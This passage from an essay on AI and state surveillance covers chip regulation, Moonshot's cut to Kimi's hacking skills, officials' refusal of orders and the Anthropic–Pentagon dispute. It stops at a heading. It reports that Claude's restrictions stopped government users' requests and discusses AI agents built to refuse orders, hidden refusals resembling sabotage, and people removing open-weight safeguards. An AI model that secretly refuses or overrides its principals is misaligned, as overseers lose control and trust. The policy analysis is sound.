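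The same formula shows how wider access creates pressure for more surveillance. Suppose voters will tolerate one disaster every ten years:

| People with the tool | Share of attackers that monitoring must stop |
|---|---|
| 1 million | 0% |
| 10 million | 90% |
| 100 million | 99% |
| 1 billion | 99.9% |

If defences cut each attacker's chance of success from 10 to 1 per cent, no monitoring is needed when 10 million people have a dangerous tool. Even then, if 100 million people have it, monitoring has to stop 90 per cent of attackers. Defence therefore protects liberty indirectly, because people feel they need less surveillance.

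These sums suit disasters that a country can survive, but are less useful for Bostrom's black balls, where the danger is that enough attackers exist to bring down civilisation. Nobody knows whether some future technology would need one attacker for that or a hundred thousand, and Bostrom treats each power of ten as about equally likely. Halving the number of attackers lowers that number by only about 0.3 of a power of ten. If the uncertainty covers three to six powers of ten, halving it would prevent collapse in only 5 to 10 per cent of cases, which is the reduction in risk that Bostrom suggests.

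### Regulating chips instead of watching people

Bostrom's imaginary bomb is hard to control because its ingredients are everywhere. The strongest AI models, by contrast, need very large numbers of specialised chips, which only a few factories make, so a government can restrict access to the chips without looking into anyone's home. *Hardware is Centralized, Software is Decentralized*, a commentary on proposals for AI regulation, accepts that limits on hardware are by far the easiest to reconcile with individual rights. It warns that limits on software or publication would require close surveillance of engineers and researchers.

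In 2026 the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, published Plan A, a proposal for the US and China to slow down AI development together. Chip factories, their customers and data centres would register with the government and accept inspections. Eventually either country could halt the chips remotely. Some readers called this a "global panopticon". The blogger Scott Alexander replied in *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State* (2026), comparing the rules to those for Xanax, an anti-anxiety drug. Its factories and pharmacies must also register and accept inspections, yet a month's supply costs $14 and most people never notice the rules.

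One weakness of the analogy is that pharmacies must record each sale of such drugs in a database that doctors can search. Most people would never appear in a register of AI chips, because one advanced chip costs around $40,000. Plan A estimates that training a leading model on ordinary devices would take 5 to 10 per cent of all the world's phones and computers. Nobody could assemble that many in secret.

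Alexander concedes that Plan A has drawbacks. It would ban the training of new open-weight models after 2030. If the output of consumer devices were on track to roughly double, governments might also have to tax the devices or make manufacturers redesign their chips so that the chips could not train AI. He thinks much of this will happen anyway, and says that in January 2026 the Trump administration already made chip makers check their customers' identities and security.

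Some readers objected most to the redesigned chips, because they want to decide for themselves what their computers do. Graphics and AI use much of the same arithmetic, so a rule that stops a home computer from training models could interfere with games or scientific work. Alexander's defenders answer that specialised chips are so much better at training that regulators can leave ordinary ones alone. That holds for now, but Alexander reports that the price of computing power falls by 30 per cent a year. At that rate, the hardware for a $100 million training run would cost $10 million in about six and a half years, even without better training methods.

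A more serious objection is that, without new open-weight models, people would have to run advanced AI on machines that governments can inspect. Plan A would let some data centres delete users' conversations, but critics point out that its strongest privacy guarantee covers at most 100,000 advanced chips, while up to 100 billion would have no such guarantee. They also note that each country could shut down the other's chips if the other broke the agreement on AI development, but nothing similar would make either government keep its privacy promises. Defenders reply that governments can already demand conversations from AI companies, and that under Plan A more companies in more countries would compete to offer privacy.

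Alexander is right that governments can count chips without reading anyone's messages. If they also check what the chips are doing, regulating hardware becomes much more like watching people. He himself worries that a government might adopt the ban on open-weight models and leave out the parts of the plan meant to spread power, such as requiring companies to publish their research.

### Kimi K3.1 Pro

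Governments can't use chip rules to recall a model that people have already downloaded, so the company that publishes it bears some of the responsibility. In October 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot AI announced Kimi K3.1 Pro, an open-weight model. Baptista (2026) reports in *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* that the company had removed material about cyberattacks from the training data and from the exercises used in later training, but kept general coding skills.

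On Moonshot's own test of finding and exploiting software flaws, the released model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, solved 81 per cent of the tasks. A version trained without the cuts to its training material solved 90.5 per cent, so the cuts doubled the failure rate. But the previous model, K3, had solved only 33.3 per cent (Constantin, 2026, *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*). The cuts therefore cancelled about a sixth of the improvement over K3.

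Moonshot said it did not want to publish a model that extended the frontier of hacking ability. By its count, a rival open-weight model from DeepSeek scored 85.7 per cent, which the uncut version of Kimi would have beaten and the released version did not. If attackers' success fell in proportion to the test score, a cut of this size would reduce disasters in the example with 10 million holders from one a year to about 0.9, a small benefit that puts nobody under surveillance.

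The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested the released model on simulated computer networks. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reports that Kimi matched Anthropic's model from June on three of the networks. No open-weight model had reached that level before, although neither model completed AISI's hardest network. Anyone with the weights can remove the remaining safeguards and try to train the model on the kind of material Moonshot left out.

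Moonshot argues that open-weight models also improve security, because more organisations can use them to check their own software, including old systems that nobody else looks at. This could help the hospital with ageing machines, if it can fix what it finds. The Chinese government has proposed banning exports of AI technology that generates malware and restricting exports of tools that use AI to find software flaws. Baptista notes that developers of open-weight models are less able to monitor how their models are used than companies that run models on their own servers.

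Companies that host models monitor their users. Alexander recalls that OpenAI banned the ChatGPT account of a user who had described scenes of gun violence and who later killed eight people in Canada, in February 2026. About a dozen employees reportedly debated whether to alert the police, and the company's leaders decided against it. To find such a user, a company has to check many harmless users' conversations, perhaps including the tenant's. If she runs Kimi on a machine she controls, no company reads what she asks it, and the same is true for an attacker.

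## Whether officials, companies and courts can refuse to take part

Whether voters ask for surveillance or officials want it for themselves, people have to carry it out. Officers read files, technicians install equipment and judges sign warrants, and any of them can refuse, stall or talk to a journalist. In January 1970 Christopher Pyle, a former captain in US Army intelligence, published an article about the roughly 1,500 Army agents watching civil rights and anti-war groups. Senate hearings followed, and the Army shut most of the programme down.

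Suppose each agent had one chance in a thousand of going public. With 1,500 agents, the chance that at least one would do so is 78 per cent. If software let 15 people do the same work, the chance would fall to 1.5 per cent.

One person can leak information, but stopping an operation by refusing to take part requires more people. If a police force needs 80 of its 100 officers to clear a square, 21 can prevent it by refusing. If machines do most of the work and any ten officers can do the rest, 91 have to refuse.

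### Soldiers and police who refused

On 9 October 1989 about 70,000 people marched through Leipzig in East Germany, where thousands of police, soldiers and factory militiamen stood ready. Some militiamen had not turned up, local party officials appealed for calm, and the commanders let the march pass. The Berlin Wall opened a month later. In Manila in 1986, tank crews stopped in front of crowds of civilians, and helicopter crews sent against a group of rebel soldiers landed and joined them. President Ferdinand Marcos fled the next day.

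But refusal often fails. In May 1989 General Xu Qinxian refused to lead his troops into Beijing to enforce martial law. His superiors replaced him, the army went in anyway, and he went to prison. Many people never refuse. In July 1942 the commander of a German police battalion of about 500 men offered to excuse any man who did not feel able to shoot the Jews of Józefów, a Polish village. The historian Christopher Browning found that about a dozen accepted at once, although more dropped out after the killing began.

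Even so, a ruler cannot know which of these cases the next order will resemble, and that uncertainty is a reason not to give it.

### What automation could remove

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that governments serve their people fairly well mainly because they need them to pay taxes, staff offices and fight wars. Governments that rely on oil revenue need their citizens less and tend to answer to them less, and Kulveit and colleagues expect a similar effect if AI produces most of a country's income.

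They describe two ways in which relying on police and soldiers restrains a government. It cannot badly mistreat the groups from which it recruits them, because those forces might overthrow it or stand aside while others do. Individuals and whole units can also refuse particular orders. AI weakens both restraints, because a government that controls its AI systems can use them to replace police and soldiers, who may have relatives among the protesters or object to their orders. Better surveillance could also let the government break up a protest before any soldier has to face it and has the chance to refuse.

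Citizens could lose influence over the state without anyone planning it, because governments have ordinary reasons to automate, such as saving money, reducing corruption and keeping up with rival states. Kulveit and colleagues accept that automation might bring citizens less crime and better public services. They call this "relative disempowerment", because people would be better off in absolute terms but have less influence.

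So far, governments have mostly automated the early steps of surveillance. Chinese police departments hired fewer officers after buying facial recognition, but people still make the arrests. Lian therefore thinks autocrats will keep depending on enforcers who may disobey. But those enforcers may know much less than Pyle did. An officer ordered to question the tenant sees a name and an address. He may not know that software flagged her for organising a meeting, or how many others it flagged.

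Replying to the paper on the forum LessWrong, the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt doubted that people would lose control gradually if developers could cheaply build AI systems that do what their users intend. People could use these systems to protect their own interests. He worried more about a few people using AI to seize power. That is a fair objection to the paper's account of gradual loss of control, but it makes the point about security forces more pressing, because people who plan to seize power have the most to gain from police who cannot refuse orders.

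Refusal can also do harm. In 1961 the police in Birmingham, Alabama, deliberately stayed away while a mob beat the Freedom Riders, who were challenging segregation on buses. A machine that enforced the law equally would have protected the riders better than those officers did.

### Software that refuses

If AI takes over officials' work, it could perhaps also take over their duty to refuse illegal orders. Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues proposed in *Law-Following AI* (2025) that developers should design AI agents, especially those working for governments, to refuse such orders. A model has no pension to lose or family to protect, so in this respect it might be harder to intimidate than a person.

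But if 1,500 copies of one model get the same order, nearly all of them will respond in the same way, so a single flaw in the training can remove every refusal at once. Among 1,500 human agents, a few would probably object to an order that the rest accept. An official can also divide an illegal job into harmless-looking tasks. One copy summarises posts from a neighbourhood forum, another matches accounts to names, and a third draws up a list of addresses, and none of them has enough information to tell what the list is for.

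Who controls the training matters even more. A government that downloads an open-weight model can train it to stop refusing. If it buys a closed model, the company decides what the model refuses. The government can test for refusals but can't be sure of finding them all. To the government, a hidden refusal looks much like sabotage. The Pentagon made this argument against Anthropic in 2026.

### The Pentagon's demand

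US military and intelligence agencies had used Anthropic's model Claude since 2024. The *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) from the US District Court for the Northern District of California describes a good relationship. Anthropic received a Top Secret clearance after 18 months of vetting and, in July 2025, reached an agreement worth up to $200 million. Its terms let the military use Claude to analyse foreign intelligence and carry out cyberattacks, but not to conduct mass surveillance of Americans or lethal autonomous warfare.

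These limits existed only in the contract. Anthropic could not see what the military asked Claude to do and had no technical means of enforcing its terms. The limits could work only if officials kept to them or somebody inside reported a breach, so even the company's refusal depended on individuals.

In autumn 2025 the Pentagon told Anthropic to accept "all lawful uses" of Claude. The company gave up most of its restrictions but kept these two. On 24 February 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, three days to agree. Hegseth said that otherwise he would label the company a supply-chain risk, or might use the Defense Production Act to force it to supply Claude without limits. He was treating Claude as both a danger to national security and essential to it.

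Amodei publicly refused on 26 February. The next day President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products. Hegseth announced the label and told military contractors to end all business with the company, including non-military business. Anthropic received the formal notice on 4 March. That day Emil Michael, the under secretary who had written the case for the label, emailed Amodei about a new draft contract and said he thought they were "very close".

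### The case for each side

The government argued mainly that the decision should rest with the president and the defence secretary, because voters choose the president, who appoints the secretary, but nobody elects the head of an AI company. Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute, who filed a brief supporting the government, accepts that a company may criticise the government and turn down its business. But Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, objects to a supplier of essential military AI keeping control over lawful uses of it.

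Michael also argued that the military could not rely on Claude, because Anthropic trains each new version and could build its own moral views into the next one without telling anyone. He said that in December the company had expected officials to phone for permission if they needed an exception to one of its limits. He added that an Anthropic executive had questioned a contractor about Claude's role in a military operation, which press reports identified as the capture of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. *US appeals court upholds Pentagon's supply chain risk label on Anthropic* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Claude's restrictions had more than once stopped it from doing what government users asked. A commander in the middle of an operation has good reason to want a tool that works every time.

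The Pentagon's spokesman, Sean Parnell, said the department had no interest in using AI for mass surveillance of Americans, which he called illegal, according to the radio station WFMD.

Amodei answered that Claude was not reliable enough to kill people without human control, and that AI enabled kinds of surveillance that existing law was not written to address. He said that Anthropic had never objected to a particular military operation, and he repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier. The company also showed that it could not change or shut down a model after delivering it. The government did not rebut this evidence, and its lawyers shifted to the risk of a "poisoned" update. That risk is real, but the lawyers conceded that Claude was no riskier in itself than any other AI model whose workings nobody fully understands.

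Both sides agreed that the Pentagon could stop buying from Anthropic. They disagreed over whether it could also punish the company for refusing.

### Two courts and two laws

Hegseth had used two different laws to label Anthropic, so the company sued in two courts on 9 March. In San Francisco, Judge Rita Lin suspended the measures challenged in her court on 26 March and ruled against them on 27 August. She found that officials had punished Anthropic for criticising them in public, which violated the First Amendment. She cited Michael's friendly email and the government's later interest in Anthropic's new Mythos model as signs that nobody seriously feared sabotage.

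Guariglia (2026) notes in *Judge Rules DOD Unlawfully Retaliated Against Anthropic* that Judge Lin did not decide whether a company's limits on the use of its technology are themselves protected speech. Her ruling therefore gives a company more protection if it makes its refusal public.

On 25 September the federal appeals court in Washington, known as the D.C. Circuit, upheld the other label by two votes to one. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) quotes the opinion by Judge Gregory Katsas at length. The two rulings compare as follows:

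| | Judge Lin, 27 August | D.C. Circuit, 25 September |
|---|---|---|
| Law behind the label | Military procurement law (section 3252) | Supply-chain security law of 2018 |
| Who counts as a risk | An "adversary" who may sabotage or subvert a system | "Any person" who may manipulate a product to deny its function |
| Why officials acted | To punish criticism | Because Anthropic refused a contract term |
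| Chance to respond | Should have come before the label | Could come afterwards |
| Result | Label struck down | Label upheld |

The rulings are compatible on what counts as a risk. A company that openly restricts its product is hardly a saboteur, but it may still "manipulate" the product in Katsas's broader sense of the word. He wrote that the 2018 law "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it", and that the court had "no quarrel" with Lin's reading of the narrower law. The judges disagree about why officials acted, and the differences between the laws don't explain this disagreement.

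Judge Karen Henderson dissented, arguing that "manipulate" should cover only deliberate subversion because it appears in a list with words such as "sabotage". She also warned that Anthropic's replacement would have to accept the Pentagon's demands or risk the same label. CCIA, a technology trade association, says in *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) that the ruling creates uncertainty for government contractors in general.

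In practice, the Pentagon can keep Claude out of its own systems and out of contractors' work on those systems. But Lin's ruling blocks the government-wide ban, and contractors can still do unrelated business with Anthropic, as Reuters' *Appeals court declines to block Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) explains.

On 13 October Anthropic asked all the active judges of the D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, arguing that the decision gave Hegseth "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). The request was still pending in late November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thinks the full court will probably grant it, because the court has reversed panel rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018.

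### What rival suppliers accepted

Hegseth told Amodei in February that the Pentagon had many other suppliers, none of whom had raised such concerns. Elon Musk's company xAI had reportedly already accepted "all lawful use" on classified systems. OpenAI announced its own deal within hours of the break with Anthropic. Its contract also allowed all lawful purposes, but OpenAI said the contract ruled out mass domestic surveillance and directing autonomous weapons. OpenAI also said it would keep its own technical safeguards, which Amodei called "safety theater" in a leaked internal memo.

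After public criticism, OpenAI added wording against the deliberate surveillance of Americans, including surveillance that uses personal data the government buys. The Pentagon therefore accepted, at least on paper, a limit close to one it had punished Anthropic for keeping. This fits Lin's account of the Pentagon's motive better than Katsas's, although OpenAI tied its limits more closely to existing law than Anthropic did and did not criticise the Pentagon in the press.

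By May the Pentagon had eight AI suppliers for its classified networks. Suppose each supplier has a 50 per cent chance of refusing an objectionable job and decides independently. The government fails to get the job done only if every supplier refuses, which happens 50 per cent of the time with one supplier, 12.5 per cent with three and 0.4 per cent with eight.

### Why "lawful" is a weak limit

A promise to allow only lawful uses restrains a government only as much as the law does. US agencies already buy location records that they would need a warrant to demand. If an agency buys the movements of every phone in a city and uses a model to identify who came to a tenants' meeting, its lawyers can argue that every step was legal. Parnell has stated that mass surveillance is illegal, but no federal statute defines the term, so the lawyers could also argue that this wasn't mass surveillance.

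In a brief supporting Anthropic, the civil-liberties groups ACLU and CDT (2026) described how much data the Pentagon and other agencies already collect and warned of the dangers of applying AI to it. The cost of reading such data has fallen much more than the law has changed.

Officials can also be wrong about what the law allows, and the public may not find out for years. A secret court repeatedly approved the NSA's bulk collection of Americans' phone records, but in 2015 a federal appeals court ruled that the law had never authorised it. A company that had promised to support all lawful uses would have had no obvious grounds to refuse before that ruling.

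Congress could close these gaps for every supplier at once. The 2024 House bill to stop agencies buying data without a warrant expired when that Congress ended. In March 2026 Senator Elissa Slotkin proposed a law that would limit the Pentagon's use of AI for domestic surveillance and autonomous killing, much as Anthropic's contract did. Reformers also have some leverage over Section 702, the lapsed law on collecting foreigners' messages, because the agencies will want Congress to renew it before the court's approvals run out in March 2027.

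The European Union has written more of its limits into law. Since February 2025, its AI Act has banned police from using live face recognition in public places, with exceptions such as searching for a missing person or preventing an imminent attack. Even then, police normally need a judge or another independent authority to approve each use. The act also bans building face-recognition databases by indiscriminately copying pictures from the internet. But it exempts military and national-security uses, so it would not have settled the dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon.

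In March 2025, Hungary's parliament let police ban Pride marches and use face recognition to identify and fine people who attended. Budapest's mayor, Gergely Karácsony, declared the June march a city event, and at least 100,000 people came. Police then announced that they would not fine the participants, although prosecutors later charged the mayor. The European ban had not stopped the Hungarian government from making this threat. The mayor's refusal to cooperate and a crowd too large to punish did more to protect the marchers. If software could also issue the fines, the size of a crowd would be less of an obstacle to punishing it.

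### When refusal works

Refusing to take part can stop a government that needs many people at once, but it does little when the government needs only one of several. In Leipzig the government needed thousands of men to act together, so each man could help block it by refusing. The Pentagon has eight AI companies to choose from, so it can do without any one of them. In 2016 Apple refused to write software that would help the FBI unlock a dead attacker's iPhone. The FBI paid someone else to break into the phone, then dropped its court case.

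When the government has few suppliers, each refusal has more effect, but the government also has a stronger reason to coerce them. Hegseth threatened to compel Anthropic when Claude was the only AI system in some classified military environments. A company in that position needs a favorable court ruling quickly. Lin suspended the measures against Anthropic 17 days after it sued, but by then more than a hundred business customers had contacted the company with worries about dealing with it. Anthropic estimated that the full measures could cut its 2026 revenue by several billion dollars. A smaller company might not have survived long enough to win in August.

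Courts can help only if someone brings them a case, and that requires people to know what is happening. Anthropic's dispute became public because the company refused before the disputed use began and could bear the consequences of saying so publicly. Officials who discover a secret programme have a harder choice, since the evidence they would need to show a judge or a journalist is often classified.

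Local governments have refused successfully under better conditions. In August 2025, an Illinois state audit found that Flock had given federal border officers access to data from the state's number-plate cameras. Evanston, a city near Chicago, switched off its 19 cameras and ended its contract. Residents knew about the cameras and could vote out the council, and no federal agency could hire another city to film Evanston's streets.

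## Which gains survive when the state has the same tools

Evanston's council could switch off its cameras, but most people can't count on an official to refuse surveillance on their behalf. We therefore assume that nobody refuses and that the government can use every AI tool its citizens can. For each of the tenant's gains from AI, we ask whether she would still have it if the city and its police had the same capability.

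### What remains and what shrinks

Gains in medical care survive when the state has the same tools, because patients benefit from AI whether or not the state uses it too. Sweden's MASAI trial randomly assigned about 106,000 women to breast screening with or without AI support. In results published in 2025, radiologists found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women with AI, against 5.0 without it. Some of the extra tumours might never have done harm, but a 2026 follow-up also counted slightly fewer cancers between screenings in the AI group.

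Gains in learning also survive, because what people learn with AI doesn't depend on what tools the government has. In a 2025 study of 194 Harvard physics students, those who worked at home with an AI tutor learned about twice as much as those in a well-taught class, and in less time. The design of the tutor matters a good deal, though. In another 2025 study, Turkish school pupils who had practised with an ordinary chatbot did 17 per cent worse than other pupils once they lost access to it.

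The security people gain from repaired software mostly survives when the state has the same AI tools. In August 2025 DARPA, the US military's research agency, held the final of a contest for AI systems that find and fix software flaws. The systems found 54 of the 70 flaws the organisers had planted and repaired 43, at an average cost of about $152 per task. Police with the same system can find the same flaws, but can't use them against someone's phone once the owner has installed the repairs.

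A gain that survives when the state has the same tools can still create records for the state to collect. In May 2025, a US court hearing a copyright case ordered OpenAI to keep ChatGPT conversations that users had deleted, a requirement that lasted until September. A patient who asks a company's model about her symptoms gets good advice but also creates a record she may be unable to erase. Whoever wins in politics could also take such gains away, especially if AI makes political conflict more decisive faster than it makes people richer.

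Anonymity survives much less well, because AI agents like the one Lermen and colleagues tested can identify the people behind many anonymous accounts for a few dollars per account. The tenant could have a model rewrite her posts in a neutral style and remove personal details. But she can't change copies that others have already made, and any post about her building has to mention it, which helps identify her.

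Protesters also lose some of the advantage of surprise when the state has the same tools. In March 2025 more than 20 London police officers entered a Quaker meeting house and arrested six women at a meeting of the protest group Youth Demand, which was planning demonstrations for April. The group had advertised the meeting, so the police had little need for AI to find it. Software that scans every such notice would let them do the same to groups too small to attract attention today. Officials lose some of that advantage too, as immigration officers did when people began reporting the officers' locations by app.

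Whether people keep the gains from organising depends on institutions. In September 2025 Nepal's government blocked 26 social media platforms. Young people protested anyway, police killed 19 of them on the first day, and the prime minister resigned the next day. Protesters then used Discord, a chat service, to debate who should lead an interim government, and the army's commanders negotiated with them. A more hostile army could have used the same public discussion to identify people to arrest.

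The same is true of exposing wrongdoing. AI makes it easier to search footage of officials, but an appeals court overturned a Chicago judge's 2025 order against immigration agents even though body-camera footage supported it.

### Buterin's defensive acceleration

Some of the gains that shrink might survive if people built different tools. The programmer Vitalik Buterin created Ethereum, a digital ledger that thousands of computers keep jointly so that no single owner controls it. In November 2023 he published *My techno-optimism*, an essay that Fortune (2023) described as a response to a manifesto by the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen. Buterin called his position d/acc, short for defensive, decentralised or differential acceleration.

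In a 2024 interview with Rob Wiblin of the careers charity 80,000 Hours, Buterin pictured humanity on a road with a bear behind it and a fork ahead, where both standing still and taking the wrong turn are dangerous. He takes seriously both the fear that AI will kill everyone and the fear that a body set up to prevent this will become a world government nobody can escape. The cryptocurrency news site Unchained quotes him complaining in 2023 about plans that involve "giving a small group of people extreme and opaque power".

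Buterin therefore wants inventors to favour technologies that help people defend themselves more than they help anyone do harm, and that spread power instead of concentrating it. A technology can meet the first condition without meeting the second. A medieval castle, for example, is excellent for defence but mainly protects the lord. In *d/acc: one year later*, Buterin (2025) contrasts it with democratic Switzerland and with Zomia, the highlands of South-East Asia where people long lived largely beyond the reach of states.

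His examples of progress in that essay include open-source vaccines, cleaner indoor air and Community Notes, a system on the social network X that adds a correction to a post only if users who usually disagree both find it helpful. He also lists zero-knowledge proofs, a cryptographic way to prove a statement without revealing anything else. Someone could use one to prove to a website that she is over 18 according to her government ID, without giving her name or date of birth.

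Buterin suggests making AI users, deployers and developers legally liable for harm. As a stronger measure, he proposes a worldwide "soft pause" built into industrial hardware, which could cut available global computing power by 90 to 99 per cent, according to ChainCatcher's *Vitalik published a long article titled "d/acc* (2025). A global off switch could itself concentrate power, which Buterin opposes. He tries to prevent this by making the switch all-or-nothing, so that whoever controls it can't turn off a rival's chips and keep their own running.

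Buterin's statements in early 2026 were mostly about Ethereum but had the same aim. On 1 January he called on it to become central infrastructure for a "more free and open internet" (Roberts 2026, in Fortune). Two weeks later he wrote that checking the whole ledger on a personal computer would become easier again, according to ForkLog's *Buterin Advocates a Return to Ethereum’s Core Values* (2026).

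One objection to d/acc is that attackers can use defensive tools too. How much a tool helps them seems to depend on what it produces along the way. A program that repairs software has to find the flaws first, and an attacker can exploit those flaws instead of repairing them. Vaccine research can require detailed knowledge of how a virus infects people. An air filter produces nothing that anyone could turn into a weapon. The case for d/acc is therefore strongest for tools like filters, and weaker for the AI tools that most need sorting into offensive and defensive.

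States can adopt these tools too. No one objects when a police station filters its air, but officials can use encryption to hide what they do. In March 2025, senior US officials discussed air strikes on Yemen in a Signal group to which they had accidentally added a journalist. They had set some of the messages to delete automatically, although the law requires officials to keep such records. Encryption protects officials' messages as well as citizens', so only a law can give citizens privacy while keeping government open, which is the arrangement Schneier prefers.

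Small groups depend on very large ones to make many of the tools they use. A family can run its lights from a solar panel without asking the power company, but it can't make the panel. Similarly, people can run their own AI models, but they can't make the chips the models run on.

Buterin himself raises the harder problem of whether small groups can stay close to the leaders at all. Suppose one AI developer starts 10 per cent ahead of another. If both double their capability every year, the leader stays 10 per cent ahead. If each one's growth rate instead rises in proportion to its capability, the lead reaches 22 per cent by the time the follower has doubled its capability. By the time the follower has grown tenfold, the leader is eleven times as capable as the follower. In the worst case Buterin describes, a single discovery lets whoever makes it take over everything. Good defences could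 help people hold out against a rival with a steady lead, but may not be enough if the lead keeps growing.

### Finding a name without seeing the list

Most of Buterin's privacy tools keep information from the state. Cryptographers have also designed ways for the state to learn one fact and nothing else, such as whether anyone on a police watchlist is on a particular flight. The airline doesn't want to hand over its passenger list, and the police don't want to reveal whom they are looking for. In the United States, airlines instead send the government every passenger's full name, date of birth and sex.

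Private set intersection is a method for finding the entries that two lists share without revealing the others. Say the passengers are Adams, Baker and Cole, and the watchlist contains Baker and Dunn. One version works like this:

1. Both sides turn names into numbers by the same public rule. Adams becomes 5, Baker 12, Cole 20 and Dunn 33.
2. Each side picks a secret power, 3 for the airline and 7 for the police. To mask a number, a side raises it to its secret power, divides by 101 and keeps the remainder. The airline masks Baker by working out 12³ = 1,728, which leaves 11.
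3. The airline sends its masked passengers to the police in random order. The police send their masked watchlist to the airline.
4. The police add their own mask to the passengers' numbers. The airline adds its mask to the watchlist numbers and returns them in the order they came.
5. The police compare the two sets of doubly masked numbers.

| Name | Number | Airline's mask only | Police mask only | Both masks |
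|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adams | 5 | 24 | | 16 |
| Baker | 12 | 11 | 38 | 29 |
| Cole | 20 | 21 | | 82 |
| Dunn | 33 | | 96 | 77 |

The only number in both sets is 29. The police know it came from the first name on their watchlist, so Baker is on the flight. The match works because the masks give the same result in either order, as (12³)⁷ and (12⁷)³ are both 12²¹.

The airline has seen only 38 and 96, so it learns how long the watchlist is but not who is on it or who matched. The police learn how many passengers there are, but can't tell that 16 and 82 stand for Adams and Cole. The masks are essential because if the airline had sent the plain numbers 5, 12 and 20, the police could have run every name in a phone book through the public rule to see which ones produced those numbers.

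With a number as small as 101, either side could find the other's secret power by trying every possible power. Real systems use numbers hundreds of digits long, or elliptic curves, which make that search hopeless. But if the weakness in elliptic curves that newspapers reported on 5 December extends to these systems, police who had stored an airline's masked list might eventually unmask it. The method also needs exact matches, so it misses misspelt names, and two people called Baker look the same unless the lists include something like a date of birth.

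### Garfinkel's case for better surveillance

In a 2018 talk, Garfinkel argued that surveillance could become both less intrusive and more accountable. He worried that too much surveillance could entrench authoritarian rule, and that too little could be dangerous if some technology made mass killing easy. He thinks better technology can weaken the trade-off people usually assume, in which reducing one danger increases the other.

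His example is a police officer who wants to know whether a bag contains a bomb. The officer learns nothing unless he opens the bag, but then he also sees everything else in it. A perfectly accurate sniffer dog would reveal only whether there was a bomb, and bystanders could hear whether it had barked. Software could screen data in a similar way, so that a human sees only the part that matters.

Set intersection applies this to records. When someone robs three banks, police may ask for the phone records from the masts near each one and look for a number that appears in all three sets, which can give them the records of tens of thousands of people. Garfinkel cites a 2014 paper that showed how to extract only the names common to all three sets, perhaps one or two people. A 2015 paper described a similar way to compare companies' tax records for fraud without collecting them, and Garfinkel believed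 Estonia had used it.

He also expects software to be easier to check than people. An auditor can examine one program instead of thousands of officers, measure how often it is wrong, and keep a reliable log of what it did. NSA staff apparently looked up former lovers often enough to have a name for it, "LOVEINT", and programs don't do this. An agency that must keep its rules secret could use zero-knowledge proofs to show the public that it follows the rules a court approved.

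Estonia already has a simple form of accountable access. Brin (2016) describes how the country tells citizens who has looked at their records and requires officials to answer questions about why. This places little burden on the state, but it suits searches of public registers better than secret investigations, which immediate notice would ruin.

Real sniffer dogs are less reassuring than the ideal one Garfinkel describes. In a 2011 experiment, 18 dogs and their handlers searched rooms that contained no drugs or explosives. The handlers reported alerts in most of the searches, and more often at spots where the researchers had led them to expect a scent. Software may be easier to test than a dog, but people still decide where it searches and what it searches for.

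Making each search less intrusive could also lead to more searches. If a new method exposes a hundredth as many innocent people per search but police run a thousand times as many searches, ten times as many innocent people are exposed. Garfinkel's argument is strongest when the number of searches stays limited.

### Who writes the list

The cryptographer Rogaway (2015) writes that "cryptography rearranges power." In the airline example, it gives power to whoever writes the watchlist. The police could add all 300 members of a tenants' association. They would then learn which members were flying, with the protocol working exactly as designed, while the airline would notice only that the list had grown by 300.

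Cryptographers have a partial remedy, in which a judge signs each name and the protocol matches only signed names. The police then can't add people on their own, but this protection depends on how carefully the judge reads what they submit.

Apple's plan to scan photos on iPhones ran into this problem. In August 2021 the company said iPhones would check photos being uploaded to iCloud against known images of child sexual abuse. For each photo, the phone would compute a perceptual hash, a short code meant to stay the same when someone resizes or compresses the photo. Apple would compare these codes with those of the known images using a form of private set intersection, and could see nothing until an account had about 30 matches. Staff would then review the matching photos.

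The 30-match threshold protected well against accidents. Apple assumed one false match in a million photos, so a person with 10,000 photos would expect 0.01 false matches, and reaching 30 by chance would be practically impossible. The threshold was weaker against someone trying to frame a person by sending them 30 matching pictures. Within two weeks of the announcement, researchers had extracted the hashing program from an iPhone and made harmless pictures with matching codes that could be used this way. Apple planned a second check on its servers to catch such pictures.

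Neither safeguard dealt with what was on the list. Apple promised to use only codes that child-safety organisations in at least two countries had supplied, and to refuse governments that asked for anything else. *Bugs in Our Pockets* (Abelson, Anderson and colleagues, 2021), by 14 security researchers including Schneier, answered that users could not verify such promises. The list has to stay secret because the images are illegal, and a phone would search for a banned leaflet in the same way. The paper described on-device scanning as bulk interception spread over everybody's phones. Apple dropped the plan in December 2022 and later made a similar argument, that scanning for one kind of material opens the way to bulk surveillance.

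Monteiro (2026), in *Security Is Not Enough*, points out that opponents of government access to encrypted data have mostly argued that it would make everyone less secure. If cryptographers solve the security problem, this argument would mostly no longer apply, although many people would still object to the access.

The Clipper chip, an early case from the 1990s, encrypted phone calls while government agencies held the keys in separate parts, to be combined on a lawful request. As Monteiro recounts, nobody found a flaw that exposed users' calls, though one flaw let users get around the government's access. The plan failed largely because companies thought that it would hold back innovation and that foreign customers would not buy a phone the US government could listen to. Better cryptography would not have reassured those customers, because they were worried about who held the keys.

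### Scanning messages in the European Union

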